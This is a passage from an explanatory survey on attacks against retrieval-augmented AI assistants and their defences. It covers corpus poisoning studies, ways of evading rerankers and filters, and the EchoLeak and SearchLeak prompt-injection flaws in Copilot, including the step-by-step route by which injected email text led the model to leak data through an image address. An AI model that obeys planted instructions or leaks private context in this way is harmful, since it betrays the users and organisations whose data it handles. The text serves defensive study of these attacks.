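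Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, trained three small models to check permissions before answering. The model writes down which permission the material requires, then which permissions the user has, then whether they match. The trained models refused nearly all unauthorised requests, including requests for knowledge stored in the model itself. This is useful to a company that has trained a model on its own files, because a search filter cannot control access to that stored knowledge.

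In tests, manipulative prompts succeeded at most 0.27 per cent of the time when the user held the wrong permission, but up to 9.12 per cent of the time against the smallest model when the user held no permission. The training also made some permitted answers less accurate. One model scored 57.0 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 67.3 per cent after ordinary training on the same material.

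Even a low leakage rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63 per cent. A company that changes its model also has to retrain the controls.

A model can also do worse than a simple rule at deciding which documents a role may see. *ARBITER* (2025) uses language models to filter requests and answers by role, but reports that the system does not yet perform well enough to deploy. Liu and colleagues report that ARBITER scored 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for a fixed filter.

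*Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues that a language model should not decide who receives a document. In its design, an accountable authority writes the policy, and separate software applies it without reading the user's request, so persuasive wording has no effect. Sun and colleagues also present their add-on as a way to strengthen existing access controls, not replace them.

A fixed check before the model reads anything is the better choice for the florist's lease, because the bakery needs none of it. The hospital can often use fixed checks too, by storing the diagnosis and the invoice as separate passages with different permissions. Controls inside the model are most useful for text that is hard to divide in advance, such as a doctor's letter that mentions an illness and an unpaid bill in the same sentence.

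## Ranking under attack: the PoisonedRAG experiment and its successors

Permission checks control who may read a passage, but they don't establish whether it is true. Suppose an assistant searches a company wiki that every employee can edit, and someone adds a page falsely saying that parental leave is 26 weeks. The page passes every permission check because all staff may read it. In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants documents like this one so that the system retrieves them and gives the answer the attacker wants.

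Thomas Germain's hot-dog page had no competitors, but the wiki page has to outrank the genuine leave policy. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that five planted passages per question are usually enough, even in a corpus of millions. The paper appeared at USENIX Security in 2025, and later studies routinely use its attack as a benchmark.

### Two conditions for a planted passage

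A planted passage *p* has to rank among the top *k* for the target question *q*, and it has to lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer *a\**:

$$p \in \text{top-}k(q;\, D \cup P) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{LLM}(q, \{p\}) = a^{*}$$

*D* is the honest corpus and *P* is the set of planted passages. The second condition is that the model gives the chosen answer when *p* is the only passage it reads. Zou and colleagues reasoned that the model would probably also give that answer when it reads *p* among other passages.

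The two conditions can conflict. A bare copy of the question ranks very high but contains no answer. On one set of questions, such copies filled the model's context but produced the chosen answer only 3 per cent of the time. False statements written without regard to ranking succeeded on 69 per cent of the same questions, and passages designed to meet both conditions succeeded on 97 per cent. On another set, the false statements alone succeeded every time because text about the right subject already ranked high enough.

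### The experiment

Zou and colleagues took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public collections and assigned each question a wrong answer. They planted five passages per question and passed the five highest-ranked passages to the model. They tested eight models released by 2023, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

| Collection | Passages in the corpus | Correct answers without attack (PaLM 2) | Chosen false answers under attack (eight models) |
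|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2.7 million | 70% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5.2 million | 80% | 93–99% |
| MS MARCO (web pages) | 8.8 million | 83% | 89–96% |

A larger corpus offered little protection. In a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded for 94 to 100 per cent of the questions. A planted passage competes for retrieval only with the legitimate passages closest to the question, so millions of passages on other subjects make no difference.

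The planted passages took nearly all of the five retrieval places, so the models usually received only false text. The experiment is therefore a limited test of how models handle conflicting evidence. When the researchers retrieved more than five passages, the extra ones were not planted, and the attack succeeded less often. It also succeeded less often, 52 to 72 per cent of the time, against an agent that could search several times.

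### What the attacker needs, and how far the result holds

The attacker in this experiment needed only write access to the corpus and knowledge of the question, and could not read the corpus, query the model or inspect the retriever. Write access is common. Anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, and some companies index support tickets that their customers write.

The attacker does not need to know the exact wording of the question. When Zou and colleagues had a model rephrase the questions, the attack's success rate fell only from 97 to 87 per cent on Natural Questions and from 91 to 79 per cent on MS MARCO. A large corpus does help with questions the attacker did not anticipate. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) planted passages written for known questions and then asked others on the same topic. At least one planted passage appeared in the results for 90.8 per cent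 of the new questions in a corpus of 10,000 documents, but for only 9.6 per cent in a corpus of 100,000.

The attack still works on newer models, though less often. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of about 73 per cent with each of three small open models, tested on 500 questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

The newer tests relied mainly on small or older models, so how the leading models of late 2026 would respond is unknown. A current model may well reject a passage saying that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, the example Zou and colleagues give. But it can't use its training to reject a false figure in a company's leave policy, because it never saw the true one.

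### Rerankers help until the attacker plans for them

The planted passages in *PoisonedRAG* contain the target question, which brings their embeddings close to the question's. A reranker processes the question and passage together, so it is more likely to detect that the question does not belong in the passage.

Yang and colleagues trained two small rerankers on ordinary questions and documents, without any examples of attacks. The system retrieved 100 candidates and the reranker kept five. The attack's success rate fell from 72.6 to 34.8 per cent with one reranker and to 31.6 per cent with the other. Ordinary accuracy rose from 33.4 to 37.4 and 41.4 per cent respectively. These accuracy figures are low, however, and a stronger system might benefit less.

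The researchers also describe a simple step that removes much of the attacker's advantage. The software appends the question to every candidate passage before reranking, so containing the question no longer distinguishes the planted passages. An operator who installs a reranker without this step should not expect the same protection.

Yang and colleagues then designed an attack to get past rerankers. Making the false passages more coherent and authoritative raised the success rate to 63.0 per cent. When the attacker could also test small changes against the reranker, altering only about 1 per cent of the characters, the rate reached 72.2 per cent, almost the same as without a reranker. Keeping the choice of reranker secret does not help much. On HotpotQA, passages tuned on one reranker succeeded for 72.8 per cent of questions with that reranker and for 65.8 per cent with the other.

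### One passage, or a whole topic

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one passage per question, because five similar passages about the same question may attract attention. Yang and colleagues' attack, using a single passage against a system with a reranker, succeeded for 58.6 per cent of Natural Questions and 31.6 per cent of MS MARCO questions.

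Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, report higher success rates for a single passage, from 61 to 91 per cent, but on much smaller corpora. For Natural Questions, they indexed 100 planted passages with at most 127 genuine ones, so nearly half the corpus was planted. Success was lowest, at 61 to 63 per cent, in their largest corpus, which had 9,139 genuine passages. Yang and colleagues' figures are probably the better guide to a system of realistic size.

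The passages in *ToxicRAG* present the false answer as an update. They acknowledge the old answer and describe invented events that supposedly changed it. A genuine policy revision has the same form, and operators often instruct models to prefer the newest information. That instruction is right for the 2026 leave policy, but it also leads models to prefer a forged update. Versioning gives some protection, provided that only the personnel office can declare that one policy replaces another.

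An attacker may also want to influence the answers to every question on a topic. Chen and colleagues tried to make a system recommend a chosen product or organisation without knowing in advance what people seeking advice would ask. In a corpus of two million Wikipedia documents, planted documents appeared in the results for more than 72 per cent of the unseen questions, and the attack succeeded for up to 31 per cent. These success rates are far lower than those in *PoisonedRAG*, but a seller may gain more from influencing up to a third of the advice on a topic than from controlling the answer to one question.

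### Checking documents on admission

The earliest chance to stop a planted passage is when it enters the corpus. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, studied a filter that compares each new document with thousands of sample questions and rejects it if it would rank high for too many of them. The filter catches documents designed to rank high for many questions, but it misses a passage aimed at a single question, because that passage looks like any other specialist text.

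In a corpus of 100,000 documents, ten planted passages passed the filter and took all ten places in the search results for their target question. The model then repeated the planted claim for 88 per cent of the questions and never did so without the attack. Further checks for suspicious groups of documents reduced the attacker's share from ten places to about 4.5 on average.

Pathak and Sharma argue that no filter of this kind can do much better. Let *A* be the distribution of planted batches of documents and *B* the distribution of honest batches. For any filter that sees only the documents and the sample questions,

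$$\text{share of attacks caught} - \text{share of honest batches rejected} \le \text{TV}(A, B)$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If TV is 0.05, a filter that rejects 1 per cent of honest batches can catch at most 6 per cent of attacks.

The inequality is sound, but it limits a filter only if honest and planted batches look alike. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier on thousands of examples. It separated planted batches perfectly from real ones, even when the real ones covered niche topics. It failed only when the honest examples included batches whose embeddings the researchers had moved to the same region as the planted ones, catching 4.2 per cent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Pathak and Sharma expect some genuine specialist uploads to fall in that region, but the experiment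 did not measure how many do, which is crucial for an operator to know.

The argument also does not cover checks on where a document came from. If the assistant accepts leave policies only from the personnel office, it will ignore the wiki page, whatever its embedding. Such a rule is harder to apply to public forums or support tickets, where most authors are strangers. An intruder with a personnel officer's password can also get around it.

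Users' questions can help reveal planted passages. A useful new document usually turns up for many different questions, whereas a planted passage turns up for its target question and little else. Pathak and Sharma built a detector that looks for new groups of documents retrieved by few different questions. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 honest uploads, it caught every attack at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

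They acknowledge that an attacker could wait until the passages are no longer new, choose a popular question or create artificial demand. The detector might also flag an honest document that few people need, such as a new rule on leave for foster parents.

### Filtering the retrieved candidates

A filter between the search and the model has fewer passages to examine and knows the question. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three checks on 50 retrieved passages:

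- A second embedding model groups the passages, and the software keeps the largest group.
- The software discards passages whose opening words closely match the question.
- If these two checks disagree, a language model judges whether a passage contradicts what it already knows.

With GPT-3.5 as the answering model, the filter reduced the attack's success rate from 67 to 3 per cent on Natural Questions, from 87 to 14 per cent on HotpotQA and from 64 to 4 per cent on MS MARCO.

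The researchers then reworded the planted passages to get past the second check, and the attack's success rate on Natural Questions rose to 32 per cent. Applying the third check to every passage lowered the rate to 15 per cent but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. That check also relies on facts the model learned in training and keeps any passage it cannot judge, so it would often keep a false claim about a company's internal rules.

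### Good ranking, useless threshold

A filter usually gives each passage a suspicion score and removes those above a threshold. Researchers often summarise the filter's quality with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A filter can rank passages perfectly and still let every planted one through. Suppose honest passages score between 0.01 and 0.05, planted ones score 0.9, and the filter removes anything above 0.5. An attacker then changes the style of the planted passages, and their scores drop to 0.1. They still rank above all the honest passages, so AUROC is still 1, but the filter now removes none of them.

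Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, measured this effect with a filter they had trained. On a collection of medical documents, the filter initially caught every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym then padded the planted passages with shuffled words to the length of ordinary ones. The filter's AUROC was still 0.953, but at the same threshold it missed 98.6 per cent of the padded passages.

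The filter had learned to treat short passages as suspicious. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained it without information about length, it missed only 2.6 per cent of the padded passages. A different type of classifier missed none, even with the length information included. The collapse is avoidable, but an operator who looks only at AUROC will not notice it.

Operators can also set the threshold using only legitimate passages, by choosing what percentage of them they are willing to lose. With a limit of 5 per cent, the original filter missed 32.1 per cent of the padded passages. If each search returns ten legitimate passages, a filter at this limit removes one for every two questions on average. That may be acceptable for a general encyclopaedia, but not for a corpus in which a single passage contains the exception to a rule.

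Sometimes a filter's ranking of passages also fails. Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the opening question from the passages that Zou and colleagues had released, and the search still retrieved 93 per cent of them. RAGuard, a published filter that they had rebuilt, missed 76.3 per cent of the shortened passages, compared with 19.1 per cent of the originals. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, a loss that adjusting the threshold cannot repair.

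These results cast doubt on many published detection rates. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 evaluations of defences. At least eight used planted passages that contained the question, and five used passages with another giveaway, such as unusual length or repeated text. Twelve did not report how many legitimate passages the defence removed at the threshold it used. Kumar and Sahaym's own experiments were small, with 40 test questions per corpus, so the exact percentages are less certain than the existence of the weakness.

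Removing every planted passage can also leave the model with nothing to answer from. When Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code of another filter, TrustRAG, with five passages retrieved per question, it returned an empty context for 84 of 100 questions because planted passages made up almost all of the retrieved passages. The user would not see the false answer, but would not get the right one from the documents either. Some attackers want this outcome and plant passages to provoke a refusal.

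### Answering separately and taking a vote

Another defence limits the influence of planted passages that have been retrieved. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. A planted passage can then affect only the answer from its own group.

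Suppose each group contains one passage. Seven passages support "eight weeks", one supports "twelve weeks", and two are silent. If an attacker corrupts two of the seven supporters so that they say "twelve weeks", the count is 5 to 3, and the answer stands. More generally, with *s* supporters, *o* opponents and *c* corrupted passages, the answer survives if

$$s - c > o + c, \quad \text{or} \quad c < \frac{s - o}{2}$$

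Here, *c* must be less than 3, because a third corrupted passage would produce a 4–4 tie. The answer is certified against two corrupted passages, meaning that it stays the same whatever text they contain, so more persuasive writing does not help the attacker. RobustRAG's actual counting rules are more complicated, because they must count "Everest" and "Mount Everest" as the same answer.

The same arithmetic applies if planted passages push supporters out of the top ten. Five planted passages, the number used in *PoisonedRAG*, could change the vote to 2 to 6. The certificate also guarantees only that the result is stable. If seven passages come from copies of the superseded 2022 policy, "twelve weeks" wins the vote without any attack.

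Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, also rely on an honest majority, but their system answers only once. It measures how each passage changes the internal state of a separate model and keeps up to half of the passages, choosing those closest to the majority. The researchers prove that this removes every planted passage if fewer than half are planted and if they differ enough from the honest ones in that model. They compared several defences with one planted passage among ten. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

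| Defence | Collection | Chosen false answers under attack | Correct answers without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Natural Questions | 38% | 78% |
| | HotpotQA | 51% | 76% |
| | MS MARCO | 32% | 86% |
| RobustRAG | Natural Questions | 6% | 67% |
| | HotpotQA | 23% | 55% |
| | MS MARCO | 6% | 79% |
| RAGSentinel | Natural Questions | 3% | 71% |
| | HotpotQA | 6% | 61% |
| | MS MARCO | 5% | 72% |

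Both defences lowered accuracy by 7 to 21 percentage points when nobody was attacking the system. RobustRAG lost the most accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. A model that reads those passages in separate groups cannot combine the facts. RobustRAG also took 3.15 seconds per question on Natural Questions, compared with 0.99 for RAGSentinel and 0.49 without a defence.

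Neither method works once the attacker controls most of the retrieved passages. When four or more of ten passages were planted, Quan and colleagues' system, running on another small model, gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. When Yang and colleagues planted five passages for a system that read only five, RobustRAG reduced the success rate of their strongest attack only from 72.2 to 69.2 per cent. Retrieving more passages makes it harder for the attacker to gain a majority, if the corpus contains enough genuine ones.

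Often the corpus does not contain enough honest passages for voting to work. The height of Everest appears in thousands of documents, but a well-kept company corpus has only one current leave policy, and perhaps only one passage with the eight-week rule. In that case, one planted passage would tie the vote and two would win it. Removing duplicates and old versions can weaken the defence further, because it leaves fewer honest passages to count. For such questions, the operator has to rely on provenance and give the personnel office's page priority over any number of wiki pages.

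If a false answer still gets through, the operator needs to find the passages behind it. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) treat this tracing as a separate stage of defence in their survey of attacks and defences, *Retrieved But Not Reliable*. Tracing requires a log of which passages the model read for each answer. If the source and author of each passage are also on record, the operator can remove the false wiki page, look for others from the same account and correct the answers employees have already received.

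## Untrusted text in the model's context: EchoLeak

A planted passage can also contain instructions for the model, an attack called indirect prompt injection. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, would have let an outsider use this attack to obtain a company's private data by sending one email to an employee.

Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the details became public on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

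### How the data could leave

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack for Aim Security. Several safeguards had to fail in turn:

1. An outsider sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions did not detect them.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. The search retrieved part of the email and placed it in the model's context beside internal files.
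3. The model followed the instructions and wrote private information into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. Copilot's filter for external links left the address in place.
5. The employee's browser tried to load the image. Its list of approved sites should have blocked the request, but an approved Microsoft service passed it on to the attacker's server, with the private information in the address.

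Aim Security called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link, but somebody still had to use Copilot. In Aim's demonstration video, the victim asks about a subject mentioned in the email, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. An attacker can easily meet this requirement, because a long email can cover many common office subjects, and the software splits it into passages that each match different questions.

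The attacker could obtain only what was in the model's context: the conversation so far, the files the search had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The best target was therefore someone who often asked Copilot about sensitive matters.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Ravia believes that no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw. Customers have to rely on Microsoft for this because a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, according to *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025) based on public information.

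The instructions could also make Copilot leave the email out of its citations. An answer's citations are therefore not a reliable record of what the model read, and an investigator needs the retriever's log.

### Why the permission check did not help

Copilot searches with the permissions of the person who asks, and the employee was allowed to open both the email and the internal files. The answer also went to the right person. But a permission check doesn't limit what a passage's author can make the model do with the other passages.

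Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Commenting on Aim's disclosure, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote that data theft becomes possible whenever a system combines private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. He had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products.

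Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Suppose the outside adviser's email about parental leave contains a hidden instruction. If the model reads only that email, there is nothing private to steal. If it also reads the memo to managers, but the software cannot send anything to an outside server, the memo's contents stay in the company.

Microsoft has since disclosed other flaws in Copilot that could reveal data to outsiders. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one with a severity of 9.3, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) lists another at 7.5. Neither flaw required a click, and Microsoft knew of no exploitation of either. The entries mention "command injection" but don't explain how the command reached Copilot, so it may not have come through retrieved text.

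### SearchLeak

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed a separate flaw in Copilot's enterprise search page. It is easy to confuse with EchoLeak because both sent data out through an image in the answer.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue number | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2026-42824 |
| Where the instruction was | In an email that the search retrieved | In a link to Copilot's search page |
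| What the victim had to do | Ask Copilot a question | Click the link |
| What the attacker could obtain | Data already in the model's context | Data that the instruction told Copilot to find |
| Severity | 9.3 | 6.5 or 7.5 |

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link that filled in the user's question to Copilot with the attacker's text. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot carried out the text as though the victim had typed it. Copilot could search the victim's email, calendar and files for something specific, such as a login code for another service.

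Even a model that followed all of its user's instructions and none from documents would have carried out this request. Excluding external email from the search would not have helped either, because the link could arrive through any messaging program and the stolen data were the victim's own.

The two severity scores come from Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes*, Microsoft's score is lower because it counted the click as a required user action, while the database recorded that no action was required. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes that Microsoft still labelled the flaw critical. Microsoft says in *CVE-2026-42824* that it has fully repaired the flaw.

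### Training models to ignore embedded instructions

A model could resist indirect injections such as EchoLeak if it recognised which instructions came from its user. This is difficult because the software joins the operator's instructions, the question and the retrieved passages into one stream of text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues explain in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that the model cannot tell which part came from which source.

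Developers now train models on large numbers of attempted injections, and models have become considerably better at resisting them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3 per cent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model failed sometimes, and some attack methods worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families.

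Gray Swan, the testing company that organises the competition, has repeated it several times. The scenarios include stealing private data, destroying files and making payments, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser, and The Decoder compares that model with Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well the model resists the company's own automated attacker.

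| Test | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition, per attempt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Anthropic's browser test, per attempt | Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards | 31.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's automated attacks, per attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
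| | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |

The tests differ too much to compare companies. But both rows for Anthropic's browser test used the same model, so the fall from 31.5 to 0.5 per cent came from the additional safeguards. Anthropic later reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

Even at GPT-6 Astra's rate, an attacker could succeed by sending many emails. At the rate in OpenAI's test, about 21 of 10,000 injected emails would succeed if each reached the model once. The rate for real attacks could be higher or lower. OpenAI trains its models against the same kind of automated attacker it used in the test, so an attacker with a different method may do better. Protection that works in one product may also fail in another. In September, Willison (2026) drew attention to an attack that broke auto mode, the protection in Anthropic's coding agent, when the agent was running Opus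 5.

Indirect attacks are also harder to resist than those a user types. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 failed more often when the attack arrived through tools or external content. One reason may be that models sometimes have to follow some of the instructions in a document, as when an employee tells an assistant to deal with the requests in a customer's email. Which requests are legitimate depends on the task, and an attacker can make a harmful one look like ordinary correspondence. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

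### Marking where the text came from

The software that builds the context has a record of where each passage came from and can pass it to the model. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes three versions of a technique called Spotlighting. The software can put a random marker before and after the untrusted text, insert a special character between its words, or convert the text into a simple code that the model can read. It also instructs the model not to obey any instructions in that text.

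Putting a marker at each end of the untrusted text is easiest, but nothing in the middle of a long email then shows that it is untrusted. Adding a special character throughout the text or encoding it marks all of it, but also changes what the model has to process, so a weaker model may misread it. Microsoft acknowledges that each version involves a tradeoff among protection, ease of use and the quality of the result.

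Marks make an injection less likely to succeed but do not rule it out. They also depend on accurate provenance. If the index lists the adviser's forwarded email under the payroll colleague's name, the software will treat the email as trusted.

Microsoft also runs a separate classifier, Prompt Shields, to detect injections before the model answers. It is trained on known attack methods, and EchoLeak got past an earlier filter of this type. More than 800 participants submitted over 370,000 prompts in a public challenge to test such defences. Microsoft therefore advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed.

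### Keeping external email out of the evidence

Instructions in an email cannot reach the model if the email never enters its context. Since June 2026, Microsoft has offered a preview of an optional rule that excludes external email from Copilot's sources. Microsoft's notice *MC1301714* (2026), updated in November, postpones the general release from January to June 2027. Microsoft had planned a similar control before EchoLeak became public. Ferreira's *Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft 365)* reproduces the April 2025 plan, which Microsoft hoped to preview that May.

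Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested the rule with a message from Google about payments. Copilot could no longer find the message, although it was still in the inbox. The rule also covered emails that had arrived before the administrator enabled it, so the same question may get a different answer once the rule is on. Asböck found that Copilot notifies users of the restriction.

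Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying the rule only to likely targets of attacks, such as executives, because much useful information arrives by external email. It also found that the rule treats email from a sister company as external if the two companies use separate Microsoft accounts, even if those accounts are formally linked.

The rule checks only the domain of the sender's address, so it would probably miss an outsider's text that a colleague has forwarded. It also does not cover a supplier's document that somebody has saved in a shared folder. An attacker who has taken over an employee's mailbox can send messages that count as internal.

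### Separating untrusted passages from private ones

Some questions need both untrusted and confidential text. A buyer might ask whether a supplier's offer fits the department's confidential budget. If the supplier's email and the budget enter the same context, an instruction in the email can affect what the model does with the budget.

The software can instead use two model calls. The first model reads only the email and returns the price as a number. The software checks that it is a number, then passes it to a second model that can read the budget. An injected instruction cannot reach the second model this way, although the price might be false. The method adds a model call and works only when the necessary information fits a strict format. If the first model returned a free-text summary, the summary could carry the instruction into the second model's context.

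Reddy and Gujral propose a simpler separation in which each answer draws on either internal or external sources, and the software includes external ones only when the user asks for them. The buyer would then have to ask two questions and compare the answers.

A more flexible approach is information-flow control. The software labels each passage as trusted or untrusted and as private or public, and transfers the labels to everything the model produces from it. It then applies a fixed rule based on those labels. For example, the rule may let the assistant answer the buyer from both documents but prevent it from sending anything produced from them to an outside address. The model can still follow the injected instruction, but the rule blocks the request that would send the budget out. Microsoft has built a research system called FIDES that works this way, and describes its protection as deterministic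 because it does not depend on how the model behaves.

But the labels spread quickly. Once an agent has read one external email, every later step that uses the same context may count as untrusted. A strict rule would then stop the agent from sending a harmless reply that mentions an internal delivery date. Microsoft's account gives no figures for how many legitimate tasks such rules would block, which would be the most useful thing for an operator to know before adopting them.

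### Closing the outgoing channels

In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the final step was a browser loading an image, which sent the data out. Microsoft says it now blocks this method, along with certain untrusted links, regardless of what the model writes. These restrictions have little effect on the usefulness of an assistant that answers from company files, because few answers need an image from another website and links to internal documents can stay. They are more of a problem for an assistant that searches the web, because readers need links to check its sources. That assistant could still allow links whose full address matches a page the search returned, and remove any address the model composed.

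A list of approved sites can fail to stop data from leaking. Both flaws let attackers send data out through Microsoft services that were on such a list. Varonis advises operators to look for approved sites that fetch any address a user supplies, because these can forward data anywhere. It also recommends removing unsafe content before the browser displays any part of an answer, because a check on the completed answer may come too late.

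Reddy and Gujral expected controls on links and images to stop an attack like EchoLeak, but in their table of remedies they don't claim the same for marking text or using internal sources by default. They ran no experiments, so this ranking is a judgement. It also conflicts with their statement that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used unknown outsiders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. That statement is more convincing, at least for instructions that arrive by email.

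Agents can leak data in more ways than a chat window can. An agent that can write to a public website or send messages can do it without an image. Microsoft notes that even an agent's use of a tool can reveal a single bit of information to someone who can observe it. Blocking every channel would make many agents useless, so Microsoft asks for the user's approval before some actions. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email, but the user has to send it. This works if the user reads the draft closely enough to notice a confidential figure, which becomes less likely when an agent asks for approval dozens of times a day.

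With these channels closed, an attacker can still manipulate the model's answer. An employee who asks for a supplier's bank details could receive the attacker's account number from an injected email and pay the next invoice to it, without any data leaving the company through Copilot.

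## Harmless documents and unsafe answers: the Bloomberg experiment

A passage can change what a model will write even if the passage contains no hidden instructions or false claims. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as questions about how to build a weapon. Researchers at Bloomberg, the financial data company, found that most of the models they tested became less safe when given passages from Wikipedia. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, with and without these passages.

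An automatic judge, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, assessed the answers. With retrieval, the share of unsafe answers from Llama 3 8B rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent, or from about 17 answers to about 514.

Of the retrieved documents, 94.7 per cent were safe. That figure alone doesn't clear the documents, because a single unsafe one may be enough. If each question came with five documents and the unsafe ones occurred at random, the share of questions with at least one would be

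$$1 - 0.947^5 \approx 0.24$$

An and colleagues therefore looked separately at answers based on safe documents. Even models that were safe without retrieval gave some unsafe answers when they used these documents. One document was enough to change a model's behaviour, and unsafe answers tended to become more common with more documents.

### Why a harmless page might have this effect

An and colleagues considered several explanations. A model may put harmless facts to harmful use, such as using a page on how shops prevent theft to tell a thief what to expect. It may draw on what it learned in training, even though the prompt tells it to answer from the documents. Or its safety training, which uses mostly short prompts, may not carry over to long ones.

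The best evidence supports the explanation based on memory. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages, which they sorted by whether the page discouraged or enabled the act. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. Eight open models averaged 1.80 without a page and 2.91 with pages that enabled the act. They still averaged 2.25 with pages that warned against it, but only 1.72 with pages on unrelated subjects, slightly lower than with no page.

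In one case, a model refused to write a bomb threat until it read a page for fire wardens about evacuating a building. The page contained no threats to copy, and the harmful details in such answers were often missing from the page. When the researchers masked a page's subject-specific words but left its warnings in place, the models refused again. A page on the subject apparently makes the model more likely to write what it already learned in training. The higher score for enabling pages shows that models also use material from the page, which may account for part of the effect.

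In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) selected the documents themselves instead of leaving this to a retriever, which gave them stricter control. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia can answer. The table shows how often the models gave the harmful information correctly.

| Model | No documents | Unrelated documents | Documents on the subject, without the answer | Documents with the answer |
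|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

Documents that contained the answer did by far the most damage. Documents on the subject without the answer barely changed the accuracy of Phi-4 and Qwen and lowered it for the other three models. But an answer can be harmful without matching the expected one. When automatic judges rated the same answers for harm, the documents without the answer clearly raised Qwen's rate of harmful answers and slightly raised Phi-4's, while the other three models stayed near or below their rates without documents.

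This only partly replicates the Bloomberg result, but it agrees well with Nawal and colleagues' results for the three models both teams tested. Pages that argued against the harmful act raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90, but had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B (1.76 to 1.93) or Gemma 3 12B (2.02 to 1.97). Whether harmless documents make a model less safe therefore seems to depend largely on the model.

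The explanation based on long contexts has the weakest support. If length were enough to weaken a model's safeguards, unrelated documents should have weakened them too, but models gave their safest answers with unrelated documents in both experiments. However, many of these models replied that the documents did not contain the answer, which could hide a weakening of the safeguards.

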